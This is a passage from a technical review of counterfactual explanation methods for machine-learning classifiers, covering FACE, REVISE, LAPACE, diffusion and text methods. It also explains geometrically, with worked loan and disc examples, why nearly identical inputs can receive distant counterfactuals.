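To avoid such mixtures, they use an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent representation, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Inputs unlike the training data tend to come back distorted. For each class, Van Looveren and Klaise take the examples that the classifier puts there, pick the few whose latent representations are closest to that of x, and average these representations. The result is the class prototype. The search then targets the nearest prototype of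 another class by adding a term to the gradient objective:

θ · ‖encoding of x' − prototype‖²

Here θ is a weight. On the digit images, the prototype term cut the average search from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds. To measure plausibility, Van Looveren and Klaise trained a separate autoencoder for each digit. They then divided the error of the new digit's autoencoder in reconstructing the counterfactual by the error of the original digit's autoencoder, so a lower ratio is better. The prototype term reduced the average ratio from 1.56 to 1.16, but a ratio above 1 means that the original digit's autoencoder still reconstructs the counterfactual better. On breast cancer data, the ratio fell further, from 2.07 to 0.94.

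The prototype can replace the prediction term, so the classifier is needed only to check the class after each step. This helps when an explainer can query a classifier but not see inside it, because estimating a gradient takes two queries per feature, or 1,568 per step for a 28-by-28-pixel image. However, prototypes lead to more changes, and although they pull the search towards realistic inputs, they don't guarantee that it ends at one.

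FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) avoids unrealistic endpoints altogether, because it returns only inputs that are already in the data. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, also want a realistic route from x to x'. They link every pair of data points that are close together, except where the step is impossible, such as a fall in age. Each link has a length:

distance between the two points × −log(density at their midpoint)

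The density, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, measures how common similar data are. A link of distance 1 has a length of 0.69 where the density is 0.5, but 4.61 where it is 0.01. At these densities, a detour through common cases can cover more than six times the distance of a direct route through rare ones and still have a shorter length. A route can end at any data point that lies in a dense enough region and that the classifier puts in the desired class with enough confidence. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the endpoint with the shortest route.

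The counterfactual is then valid and real, and every step towards it is small. It isn't necessarily the closest counterfactual, and the method may find none. In Poyiadzi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, strict settings returned nothing, looser ones gave a good counterfactual, and still looser ones gave a bad one.

The density is an estimate, and the counterfactual can also depend on which records happen to be sampled. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a sample of the records because a widely used implementation of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also looks for a route through likely cases, but gets the likelihoods from a Bayesian network, a probability model built from the dependencies between features.

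### Searching in a latent space

Another way to keep counterfactuals realistic is to search a latent space and decode the result. These methods usually use a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that nearby latent points decode to similar inputs and randomly drawn points decode to realistic ones.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, call their version REVISE. It encodes x as a latent point z and takes gradient steps that reduce

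loss(f(G(z)), desired class) + λ · d(x, G(z))

where G is the decoder. It stops as soon as the classifier puts G(z) in the desired class. This is the gradient search from before with a decoder in front of the classifier, and *Counterfactual Training* (2026) writes both as a single objective in which G may simply leave its input unchanged. *Latent-CF* (2020) found that even plain gradient descent in an autoencoder's latent space was a reasonable compromise between the speed of simple feature changes and the realism of more complex methods.

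The search still depends on λ and can still get stuck, and a decoded point is only as realistic as the decoder makes it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a credit customer's most recent bill is 2,050 and their largest bill in six months is 2,240. REVISE's counterfactual changes these to about 2,060 and 1,549, which is impossible because the largest bill can't be smaller than the most recent one. Searching over the original features would allow a constraint that forbids this, but without one, that search can produce the same kind of contradiction. For the same customer, a competing method for linear classifiers raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 but left the largest payment in six months at 110.

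A generator from October 2025 does without gradient search. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, train an autoencoder whose latent space consists of bell-shaped clusters, with five clusters reserved for each class. They train it on the classifier's decisions rather than on the true labels. Their explainer, LAPACE, encodes x as z and draws a straight line from z to the centre c of each cluster in the desired class. It then decodes points along the line:

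G((1 − τ)z + τc), for τ from 0 to 1

The classifier labels each decoded point. The first valid one is usually close to x, and later ones tend to be more typical of the desired class. Every line ends at one of the same five centres, so if the classifier assigns the desired class to all five decoded centres, every input is guaranteed a valid counterfactual. All the centres passed this check in tests with two classifiers on each of four datasets. The drawback is that the endpoints do not depend on x, much like an explainer that returns (2, 2) for every input.

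LAPACE's counterfactuals were the most plausible of the six methods compared, though two methods based on nearby data points gave counterfactuals closer to the original input. Unlike FACE, LAPACE doesn't disclose a real person's record. It handles categorical data less well than numerical data. When Jiang and colleagues trained new classifiers on data sampled from the autoencoder instead of real data, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on the two purely numerical datasets, but by about 13 points on census data with many categories.

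### Images

Images have so many pixels that gradient search can often change the predicted class without visibly changing the image. Methods for images therefore nearly always rely on a generative model, and many now use a diffusion model. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it a little at a time. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new, realistic image.

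To produce a counterfactual, the explainer adds only some noise to x, so that the broad layout survives, and then removes it in steps. At each step it also nudges the image towards the desired class. Bayes' rule shows how the two fit together:

∇ log p(xₜ | y') = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y' | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the partly noisy image, y' now stands for the desired class, p is a probability and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which makes the image more realistic, and the classifier supplies the second. Another term keeps the image close to x.

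An ordinary classifier is trained on clean images, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) solves this by finishing the denoising at every step, so that the classifier always receives a clean image, but this makes the method slow. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) combines the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier trained to resist tiny perturbations, so the result no longer depends on the first classifier alone. Neither method guarantees that the counterfactual is valid or that it changes the input as little as possible, and because the noise is random, two runs can return different images. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) adapts diffusion to tabular data and works directly on the features.

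Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, criticise two older ways of computing counterfactuals for images. The first, gradient search in a latent space, can stall because the gradients become too small to follow. It also typically stops just past the decision boundary, so an image that the classifier labels a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. The second uses a generator that takes the class as a separate input and produces the counterfactual when that input is changed, but it needs a new generator for every classifier.

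LeapFactual uses flow matching, which trains a network to move points smoothly from random noise to real data. Each training step uses a random noise point z₀ and the latent representation z₁ of an image that the classifier puts in class c. The network learns to output the direction z₁ − z₀ at a point near the line between them, given c. To explain an image, LeapFactual runs the flow backwards from the image's latent representation with the original class as c, which removes what is specific to that class. It then runs the flow forwards with the desired class. If the image is a handwritten 8 and the desired class is 6, the aim is a 6 in the same handwriting.

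This method requires only the classifier's decisions, so a group of human annotators can serve as the classifier. Training the flow involves random sampling, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the result is valid or as close as possible to x. Cao and colleagues aim for images that are typical of the true class even where the classifier's boundary is wrong, so it is less clear how much such an image reveals about the classifier.

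### Text

Words are discrete, so a small gradient step from "dull" doesn't lead to another word. Methods for text instead replace words and check how the classifier responds. For MiCE (Minimal Contrastive Editing), Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) start with a language model that fills gaps in text. They train it further on texts with passages removed and the class written in front, so that it learns to fill the gaps to suit the class.

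Suppose a classifier labels the film review "a dull story with a fine cast" negative, and we want a positive version. MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that matter most to the decision, perhaps just "dull", and removes them. It then puts the label "positive" in front of the review and samples several replacements, such as "gripping" or "clever". The classifier scores the results, and MiCE keeps the most promising ones for further editing. It also uses binary search to find a small share of words whose replacement is enough to change the class.

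The classifier's check ensures that a successful edit is valid, and the language model usually keeps it fluent. But the search covers only a few of the possible edits, so it may miss a smaller valid one, and different random samples can produce different wording.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, which converts text, images and tables into table-like features so that one procedure can handle them all. It first looks for any change that alters the predicted class, however large, and then reduces the distance to the original input. The final counterfactual can therefore depend on which one it found first.

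## Why nearly identical inputs can have distant counterfactuals

Even a perfect search can give similar people different counterfactuals, as may well happen with a search that stops early or starts from a random point. If an explainer always finds the exact nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance, many classifiers will still have some nearly identical inputs whose nearest counterfactuals are far apart, because of the shape of the target region.

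### When the nearest counterfactual is stable

Mathematicians call the nearest counterfactual the projection of x onto the target region. If the region is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, at least one closest point exists. If it is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, there is exactly one closest point. If there were two, the midpoint between them would also be in the region and would be closer to x.

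Projection onto a closed convex region also never magnifies differences. Let p be the nearest counterfactual of x, and q that of another input y. The line from p to q stays inside the region, and no point of the region is closer to x than p, so a step from p towards q cannot bring us closer to x. The angle at p between the directions to x and to q is therefore at least 90 degrees. The same argument applies at q, which gives two inequalities:

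(x − p)·(q − p) ≤ 0 and (y − q)·(p − q) ≤ 0

Adding them and rearranging gives:

‖q − p‖² ≤ (y − x)·(q − p)

The right-hand side is at most ‖y − x‖ times ‖q − p‖, so ‖q − p‖ ≤ ‖y − x‖, which means the counterfactuals are never further apart than the inputs. The same inequality shows that the squared shift of the counterfactual plus the squared shift of the recommended change is at most the squared shift of the input. For the linear classifier with 100 features, the expected values of these squared shifts were 99, 1 and 100, so the two sides were equal.

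The loan rule has a convex target region, and so does a rule that requires an income of at least 1 and savings of at least 1. A rule that requires at least one of the two does not, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both qualify but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), doesn't. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the target region is convex and the score is continuous, the recommended change varies continuously with the input. They add that only very simple classifiers meet this condition.

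They also note that every input has a unique projection only if the target region is convex. If the region is closed but not convex, at least one refused input has two or more nearest counterfactuals, and this section calls such an input tied. Suppose x is tied between p and q. Moving x slightly towards p reduces the distance to p by the full length of the move and the distance to every other equally close point by less, so p becomes the only nearest counterfactual. Moving x slightly towards q instead makes q the only one. Two inputs can therefore be as close together as we like and still have p and q as their counterfactuals, and no rule for breaking the tie at x can prevent this.

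These results depend on Euclidean distance. If distance is the sum of absolute changes and the lender requires a + b ≥ 4, every applicant below the threshold has many equally close counterfactuals, because each unit of the shortfall can come from income or savings. In that case, a fixed rule such as "always raise income" does prevent jumps.

### A jump on a line

The simplest example has one feature and a classifier that accepts x when |x| is at least 1. The target region has two separate pieces, x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1. The nearest counterfactual is −1 for the input −0.01 and 1 for the input 0.01, so inputs 0.02 apart have counterfactuals 2 apart, a hundred times as far. Moving these two inputs closer to 0 makes the ratio even larger, so no fixed k can satisfy Leofante and Potyka's condition. The inputs −0.01 and −0.5 are farther apart but share the counterfactual −1, because the nearest counterfactual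 changes abruptly only at 0, which is equally far from −1 and 1.

Fokkema and colleagues give a more practical example, based on one author's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their classifier squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. It accepts the photo if the result is at least about 5,961, a gap of about 77 grey levels in either direction. Suppose the person is one level lighter than the background. The nearest counterfactual makes the person lighter and the background darker. If the person is instead one level darker in an almost identical photo, the nearest counterfactual makes the person darker and the background lighter. Both pieces of advice are correct, but a user who received them for two photos from the same session would probably think the system was broken.

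### A disc, where instability starts before the jump

On the line, nearly identical inputs on the same side of 0 have counterfactuals that are close together. With two features, a small change in the input can move the counterfactual much further, even when the input is far from the tie.

Suppose a classifier rejects every input inside a circle of radius r centred at the origin and accepts the rest. The nearest counterfactual of a rejected input x at distance ρ from the centre lies straight outwards, at (r/ρ)x. For the centre itself, all points on the circle are equally near. The counterfactuals of x and −x are therefore 2r apart, however close both inputs are to the centre. Leofante and Potyka use this example to show that exact explainers can fail their condition.

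Two nearby inputs at the same distance ρ from the centre form a triangle with it. Their counterfactuals form the same triangle enlarged by a factor of r/ρ, so they are r/ρ times as far apart as the inputs. The table shows the effect for r = 1 and inputs 0.01 apart.

| Distance of both inputs from the centre | Magnification | Distance between the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
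| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

The projection gets more sensitive as the inputs approach the tie. It still changes continuously here, and none of these pairs lies on opposite sides of the centre. It is sensitive only to sideways differences, because two inputs on the same line out from the centre have the same counterfactual. Whether two similar applicants get similar advice can therefore depend on which features they differ in.

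If the classifier instead accepts inputs inside the circle and rejects those outside, the target region is convex. The factor is still r/ρ, but ρ is now larger than r, so the counterfactuals are closer together than the inputs. The stability of counterfactuals can therefore depend on which side of the boundary the inputs are on.

The disc is an example of a general result. Mathematicians call the distance from a region to the nearest tied input the region's reach. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) includes a lemma that if two inputs are within a distance h of a set of reach R, and h is less than R, projecting them onto the set multiplies the distance between them by at most R/(R − h). The outside of the circle has reach r, and an input at distance ρ from the centre is h = r − ρ away from it, which gives r/ρ again. A convex region has no ties,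 so its reach is infinite and the bound is 1.

*Medial axis detects non-Lipschitz normally embedded points* (2024) describes the same behaviour without a formula. Every input that is neither tied nor a limit of tied inputs has a neighbourhood in which the magnification is bounded. The projection is discontinuous at the tied inputs, which make up the "medial axis" of the title.

### Why ReLU networks create so many ties

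*On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) explains that a ReLU network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. With two features, each neuron in the first layer switches on along a straight line. These lines cut the plane into regions, and inside each region the next layer receives a linear function of the input. A second-layer neuron therefore also switches on along a straight line within a region, but the line can bend where it enters the next one. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls these lines "bent hyperplanes" and notes that those of the first layer do not bend. The decision boundary is likewise straight within each region and can bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

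Two neurons are enough to produce a jump. Suppose savings b are never negative, and a lender's network computes the score

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b)

and approves a loan when the score is at least 1. If income a is larger than b, the score is (a − b) + b = a. Otherwise it is b. The network therefore approves anyone whose income or savings reach 1, and its boundary has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). An applicant at (0.51, 0.5) has the nearest counterfactual (1, 0.5), which means earning more. An applicant at (0.5, 0.51) has (0.5, 1), which means saving more. The applicants are 0.014 apart and their counterfactuals 0.71 apart.

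A corner pointing the other way does not give similar applicants distant counterfactuals. The score ReLU(b) − ReLU(b − a) equals the smaller of a and b, so with the same threshold the lender approves only people for whom both a and b reach it. The target region is then convex, and (1, 1) is the nearest counterfactual for both applicants.

In general, suppose the refused region has a corner with an angle θ of less than 180 degrees. Inputs close to the corner and halfway between its two edges are tied. If the cost of reaching either edge is c, the two counterfactuals are

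2c · cos(θ/2)

apart. For the right-angled corner this is 1.41c. For a slight bend, with θ = 170 degrees, it is only 0.17c. A boundary with many slight bends therefore has many ties, but each causes a jump that is small compared with the cost.

Every corner has an angle of less than 180 degrees on one side, and some inputs on that side have ties for the nearest counterfactual. These ties start at the corner, so the target region has zero reach and the lemma gives no guarantee, however close the inputs are to the boundary.

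Even small ReLU networks divide their input space into many linear regions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons divides the plane into 137 regions, the most that 16 straight lines can produce. With four such layers, the average is about 2,128. The decision boundary crosses only some of these regions, so we can't work out how many corners it has from these counts alone.

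Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023) count the pieces of the decision boundary itself in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*. They trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 30 neurons to separate classes arranged in a spiral. After ordinary training, the networks averaged 1,915 linear regions and 377 straight boundary pieces, which implies hundreds of corners in a problem with only two features. Adversarial training, which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to cause mistakes, reduced the average to 259 pieces, and adding random noise to the training inputs reduced it to 272. Both methods also raised test accuracy from about 94 to over 99 per cent, which suggests that many of the extra corners were probably unnecessary.

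The count does not measure how long the pieces are or how they are arranged, as Piwek and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect classifier would produce ties on a spiral, because each arm of one class lies between arms of the other, so an input halfway across an arm has counterfactuals at similar distances on both sides. Other ties come from the network's accidental corners.

Nobody can count the pieces of a large image classifier's boundary with this method, but researchers can measure the boundary's shape near individual images. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, did this for classifiers of small photographs. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. In some directions, then, it curves around the image as the circle does, so sideways differences between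 inputs become larger differences between their counterfactuals.

They also searched for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible to the image. They found many in which it was only slightly further away than at its closest point. Small changes to the input can reverse near-ties like these. Suppose an input has two candidate counterfactuals in perpendicular directions, one of them 1 per cent further away than the other. Moving the input by about 0.7 per cent of the distance to the nearer one is enough to make them equally close.

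This is indirect evidence about counterfactuals. Paiton and colleagues looked for the boundary with any other class, whereas an explainer usually targets one class. The close boundary points may also lie on one continuous surface, in which case the nearest counterfactual would move quickly along it instead of jumping. And the boundary was much flatter in random directions than in the directions where it was closest, so two images that differ by random camera noise may be more likely to have similar counterfactuals than two that differ along those closest directions.

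Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, which reduces the magnification at a given distance. But it also moved them farther from the images, which increases the magnification wherever the boundary curves around the input. The measurements don't show which effect is larger.

### Why no explainer can avoid jumps for every classifier

Fokkema and colleagues prove that no explainer can avoid these jumps for every classifier and still give useful advice, even if it doesn't have to return the nearest counterfactual. Their theorem covers any method that gives each input x a recommended change φ(x), and it has three main premises.

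The first is continuity, which means that φ(x) must not jump as x varies. This is a weak requirement, since a continuous function can still magnify small differences a thousandfold. An explainer that satisfies Leofante and Potyka's condition is continuous among refused inputs, so anything that rules out continuity there also rules out their condition.

The second is a limit δ on how much a person can change their features. For example, an applicant may be able to raise their income by a tenth within a year but not double it.

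The third premise, recourse sensitivity, says what makes advice useful. If at least one acceptable point lies within a distance δ of x, then φ(x) has to point towards such a point:

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some acceptable y within reach

This requirement is also lenient. Only the direction of the advice matters, not its length, and it may lead to any acceptable point within reach, not just the nearest. If there is no such point, φ(x) can be anything. The requirement rules out only advice that doesn't lead a person to an acceptable point when one is within reach, including advice to change nothing.

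By the theorem, for every δ greater than zero, there is a classifier with a continuous score for which no φ is both continuous and recourse sensitive. (This requires some technical conditions, for example that the input space contains a line segment longer than δ.) Nearest counterfactuals are always recourse sensitive, so for such a classifier they must change abruptly between some nearly identical inputs.

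The proof is short for the classifier that accepts x when |x| is at least 1. Let δ = 1.2.

1. A refused person can succeed by moving right if x + 1.2 ≥ 1, which means x ≥ −0.2.
2. They can succeed by moving left if x − 1.2 ≤ −1, which means x ≤ 0.2.
3. Everyone can therefore succeed in at least one direction. People below −0.2 can only go left, so φ must be negative there. People above 0.2 can only go right, so φ must be positive there.
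4. A continuous function that is negative below −0.2 and positive above 0.2 must be zero somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2.
5. But everyone in that interval is refused and could succeed by moving in either direction, so φ is not allowed to be zero there. No continuous φ can meet the requirement.

The limit on reach does real work in this argument, as we can see by changing it.

| Limit δ | Who can succeed by going left | Who can succeed by going right | Can φ be continuous? |
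|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | x ≤ −0.2 | x ≥ 0.2 | Yes |
| 1.2 | x ≤ 0.2 | x ≥ −0.2 | No |
| 2 | Everyone | Everyone | Yes |

In this example, the conflict arises only when δ is at least 1 and less than 2. With δ = 0.8, people between −0.2 and 0.2 cannot succeed, so φ can pass through zero there without misleading anyone. With δ = 2 or more, the same advice, "go right", works for everyone. The theorem holds for every δ because its proof builds a different classifier for each one, with a refused interval wide enough that some people can reach only one side.

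"Always go right" is not good advice, because it sends a person at −0.99 to 1, a move of 1.99, when a move of 0.01 to the left would have been enough. Without a limit on how far the advice can move someone, continuity is possible here, but only if some people are told to make moves much larger than necessary. The limit represents the requirement that people should be able to follow the advice they get.

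The same result holds for the disc. When its radius is 1, no continuous φ works for δ from 1 up to 2, but one does if δ is less than 1 or more than 2. The proof replaces step 4 with the corresponding theorem for several dimensions.

Some classifiers avoid this problem, for example those with a convex target region. Fokkema and colleagues work out exactly when it arises for inputs on a line. If everyone starts out refused, a continuous φ exists only if we can assign each person who can succeed a direction that works for them, so that the "left" and "right" groups do not touch. This is impossible when the people who can succeed by moving left partly overlap with those who can succeed by moving right, as they do when δ = 1.2. Fokkema and colleagues expect the same conflict in most models used in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and even linear models with one squared feature.

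Continuous explanation methods must therefore fail to give recourse for at least one input. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of the score over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous. If the score is x², SmoothGrad returns 2x, which points the right way everywhere except at 0, where it gives no direction. It failed in the same way on the photo classifier when a person was exactly as bright as the background, giving every pixel a weight of zero. LIME and SHAP, two other widely used methods that weight each feature, gave every pixel the same weight, which also fails to give recourse because making the whole photo lighter or darker does not increase the contrast.

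Fokkema and colleagues also prove a more general positive result that lets the target region differ from person to person. If the target region is closed and doesn't suddenly grow, shrink or shift as the input varies, the recommended change is continuous at every input with a unique nearest counterfactual. In their example, a person wants to double a score of e^(b‖x‖), where b is a positive constant. The person has to move outwards by (ln 2)/b, so the target region is the outside of a circle, which is not convex. Only the centre has more than one nearest counterfactual, and the example excludes it from the input space.

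The recommended change is then continuous everywhere, but two close inputs can still have counterfactuals that are much farther apart. At distance ρ from the missing centre, the counterfactual magnifies sideways differences between inputs by a factor of 1 + (ln 2)/(bρ), which is about 70 when b = 1 and ρ = 0.01.

### Ties are rare, but inputs near them may not be

One reply is that ties hardly ever happen. The line and disc examples each have a single tied input, and near the corner of the two-neuron network the tied inputs form a line, which has no area. Fokkema and colleagues cite a 1945 result by Paul Erdős, which implies that the tied inputs have measure zero for any closed target region. If applicants come from a smooth distribution over the input space, the probability of an exact tie is zero.

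Fokkema and colleagues reject this as a way out, because the jump at a tie also matters for people near it. If refused applicants are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the tie at 0, five per cent of them are within 0.05 of it. For each of these, a possible applicant less than 0.05 away would get the opposite advice. They add that in extreme cases everyone could be close to a jump.

How many people are affected depends on the geometry and on where their inputs lie. If inputs fill a disc evenly, a quarter of them are within half the radius of the centre, where sideways differences between inputs at least double in their counterfactuals. In a ten-dimensional ball, the share is 1 in 1,024, which suggests that few people are affected. But the share can be much larger if only one of the ten features matters to the classifier. If it accepts values of −1 or below and 1 or above, and inputs are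 spread evenly between the two, 5 per cent of them are within 0.05 of 0, the point equally far from both accepted ranges. This share is the same however many other features there are.

Exact ties can be common in practice, since Erdős's result concerns features that vary continuously and recorded values are often rounded. If a form records x to one decimal place, there are only 19 refused values between −1 and 1, and one of them, 0, is a tie.

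### The cost cannot jump, and it limits the jump

Although the counterfactual can jump, its cost can't. Recall that anyone can use the nearest counterfactual of another person who received the same decision, at a cost of at most that person's cost plus the distance between the two. If c(x) is the cost of the nearest counterfactual of x, then for two such inputs x and y:

|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Leofante and Potyka's proof also covers target regions that have no nearest counterfactual, such as the lender's region of scores above 4. It works for any symmetric distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). On the line, −0.01 and 0.01 have counterfactuals at opposite ends, but each input is 0.99 away from its counterfactual.

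Artelt and colleagues illustrate a common complaint about unstable explanations with two financially similar people who are both refused a loan. One needs a small rise in monthly income, while the other needs a large rise plus other changes. This cannot happen if the explainer finds exact nearest counterfactuals and the same distance measures both how similar the people are and how hard the changes are. The two people may need different changes, but those changes must be about equally hard by that measure. A large difference in difficulty would have to come from an imperfect search or from a distance that doesn't match the real effort involved.

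The cost also limits how far the counterfactual can jump. Artelt and colleagues prove that if y is within a distance ε of x, then:

distance between the nearest counterfactuals ≤ 2ε + 2c(x)

We can see why by following a path from x' to x, then to y, and then to y', the nearest counterfactual of y. The first step has length c(x), the second has length at most ε, and the third has length c(y), which is at most c(x) + ε.

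Artelt and colleagues call their bound rather loose, and for a linear classifier it is. The loan applicant at (1, 1) is 0.45 away from their counterfactual. For this applicant and a neighbour 0.1 away, the bound allows the two counterfactuals to be 1.09 apart, but the projection argument shows that they are at most 0.1 apart. Without convexity, however, the bound can be almost exact. For the inputs −0.01 and 0.01 on the line, the bound is 2.02 and the true distance between the counterfactuals is 2.

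Large jumps can therefore affect only people far from the decision boundary. If someone could get the loan with a change of 0.05, their counterfactual is at most 0.12 from that of any neighbour within 0.01. This also limits the extreme case in which everyone is close to a jump. With one feature, each refused interval between two accepted ones has a single tie, at its midpoint. Everyone can be within 0.01 of a tie only if every such interval is at most 0.02 wide, and then no jump is larger than 0.02. With more features, ties can be packed more closely. In a refused region shaped like a regular polygon with 100 sides, lines of ties run from all 100 corners to the centre, so an input near the centre is close to many of them at once. Crossing one line causes a jump of only about 6 per cent of the cost, but moving the input in a small circle around the centre crosses all of them and moves the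 counterfactual all the way round the polygon.

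## How the search adds instability of its own

The jumps described so far come from the shape of the target region, so even a perfect search would produce them. An approximate search can add more, even where the nearest counterfactual doesn't move.

### Where the search starts and stops

Suppose a lender's network scores applicants on income alone. The score is 0 up to an income of 1, rises steadily to 0.6 at an income of 2.2, and stays there until 3. It then rises steadily to 1 at an income of 4 and stays at 1. Four ReLU neurons can compute this score. The lender approves applicants who score at least 0.5, which means those with incomes of 2 or more. The target region is convex, and an income of 2 is the nearest counterfactual for every refused applicant.

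Suppose the explainer uses Wachter and colleagues' penalised objective with a target score of 1, λ = 10 and the absolute change in income as the distance. For an applicant with an income of 1.5, the objective has local minima at 2.2 and about 3.69, and both are valid. The search ends at 2.2 if it starts below 3 and at 3.69 if it starts above 3. If starting points are drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 5, the search ends at 3.69 in 40 per cent of runs. Two identical applicants can therefore get counterfactuals about 1.49 apart.

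The explainer can remove this luck by searching many times and keeping the result with the lowest objective, but the answer then depends heavily on λ. With λ = 10 the best result is 2.2, and with λ = 11 it is 3.72, because the penalty for a score of 0.6 now outweighs the extra distance. The result also depends on the stopping rule. A search that stops at the first valid point returns an income of about 2 if it starts from the applicant's own income, but if it starts from a random point above 2, it returns that point unchanged because it is already valid.

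In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023) found little research on how an explainer's own settings affect its counterfactuals. However, they warn that different weights in the objective can change the explanations dramatically.

Some explainers use randomness deliberately. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) describes a gradient search for classifiers of graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The search can get stuck near the original graph, so the method adds a little random noise to the starting point to help it explore. This may lead to better counterfactuals, but two runs on the same graph can produce different ones unless the explainer fixes the random seed.

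### Sensitivity without a jump

A search can also be unstable when it always follows the same local minimum. Let G(x, x') be a smooth objective, and let E(x) now stand for the local minimum that the search finds. At that point, the slope of G with respect to x' is zero:

∂G/∂x' = 0 at x' = E(x)

If the input moves slightly, the minimum moves with it and the slope there stays at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to x gives:

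∂²G/∂x'∂x + (∂²G/∂x'²) · E'(x) = 0

We can solve this for the sensitivity of the counterfactual to the input:

E'(x) = −(∂²G/∂x'²)⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂x'∂x

Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016) derive this formula for general minimisation problems in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*. It applies the implicit function theorem, which *On the Differentiability of the Solution to Convex Optimization Problems* (2018) states in full. The theorem requires ∂²G/∂x'² to be invertible. With one feature, this means the curvature of the objective at the solution must not be zero. The formula also doesn't apply where the solution lies on a kink, as it does at 2.2 in the lender's network.

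Suppose there is one feature and G = (x' − x)² + λL(x'), where L is the loss on the score. The mixed derivative ∂²G/∂x'∂x is then −2 and the curvature is c = 2 + λL''(x'), so:

E'(x) = 2/c

When the curvature is 2, the counterfactual moves as far as the input does. At 0.1 it moves 20 times as far as the input, and at 0.01 it moves 200 times as far. The sensitivity grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero, because a slight tilt moves the lowest point of a nearly flat valley a long way. With several features, the same formula applies along the direction in which the objective curves least.

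This can happen even with a single neuron. Suppose the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is income, scaled so that the lender approves anyone at 0 or above. The nearest counterfactual is again the same for every refused applicant, this time a = 0. But if the loss is the squared gap between the score and 1, the loss curves downwards wherever the score is below a third. Its second derivative falls as low as about −0.1202, which limits how far λ can rise before the curvature reaches zero.

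| λ | Movement of the solution relative to the input, at the most sensitive input |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.5 times |
| 15 | 10 times |
| 16 | 26 times |
| 16.6 | more than 400 times |

The most sensitive solutions have a score of only 0.14, so an explainer would reject them and increase λ. But when λ is above about 16.64, some inputs have two local minima, and the search can jump between them. With λ = 50 and each search starting at the applicant's own position, an applicant at −4.84 gets the valid counterfactual 0.31, but the search for an applicant at −4.85 gets stuck at −3.87, where the score is 0.02. If the explainer doubles λ and tries again, the second applicant gets 0.92, so two applicants 0.01 apart receive counterfactuals 0.61 apart.

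### Large differences in cost

An imperfect search can also make one applicant's advice much more demanding than a similar applicant's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a developer can train a neural network so that slightly shifting the input makes a gradient search return counterfactuals that require changes up to 20 times smaller. Exact search could not produce such a gap, because the distances from two inputs with the same decision to their nearest counterfactuals can't differ by more than the distance between the inputs.

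In the 20-fold case, which used data on crime in US communities, the average cost fell from 35.3 to 1.8. Slack and colleagues measured both costs from the original input, so the lower-cost counterfactuals were available without the shift, and the search from the original input had missed them.

The shift in that case was small, totalling 0.80 across 99 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In one test on credit data, however, it totalled 2.50 across only 7 features, an average of more than a third of a standard deviation per feature, and it only halved the cost. These networks had four layers of 200 neurons, and their developers designed them to behave this way, so we can't tell from these results how often ordinary training leads to such large gaps.

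The starting point made a large difference here too. When the search on the crime data began from a noisy copy of the input, the shift reduced the cost by a factor of only 1.2. That network was also less accurate, at 75 per cent against 81.

### Noisy images and missing values

In *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025) trained ordinary convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on handwritten digits. They then used three explainers to turn other digits into an 8. REVISE searches a latent space by gradient descent. C3LT trains an extra network to move an image's latent representation towards the desired class, and CounteRGAN trains a network to produce the changes to the image directly. The researchers added random noise to the input images, with a magnitude of 0.001 to 0.01 to keep them visually similar, and compared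 the counterfactuals before and after.

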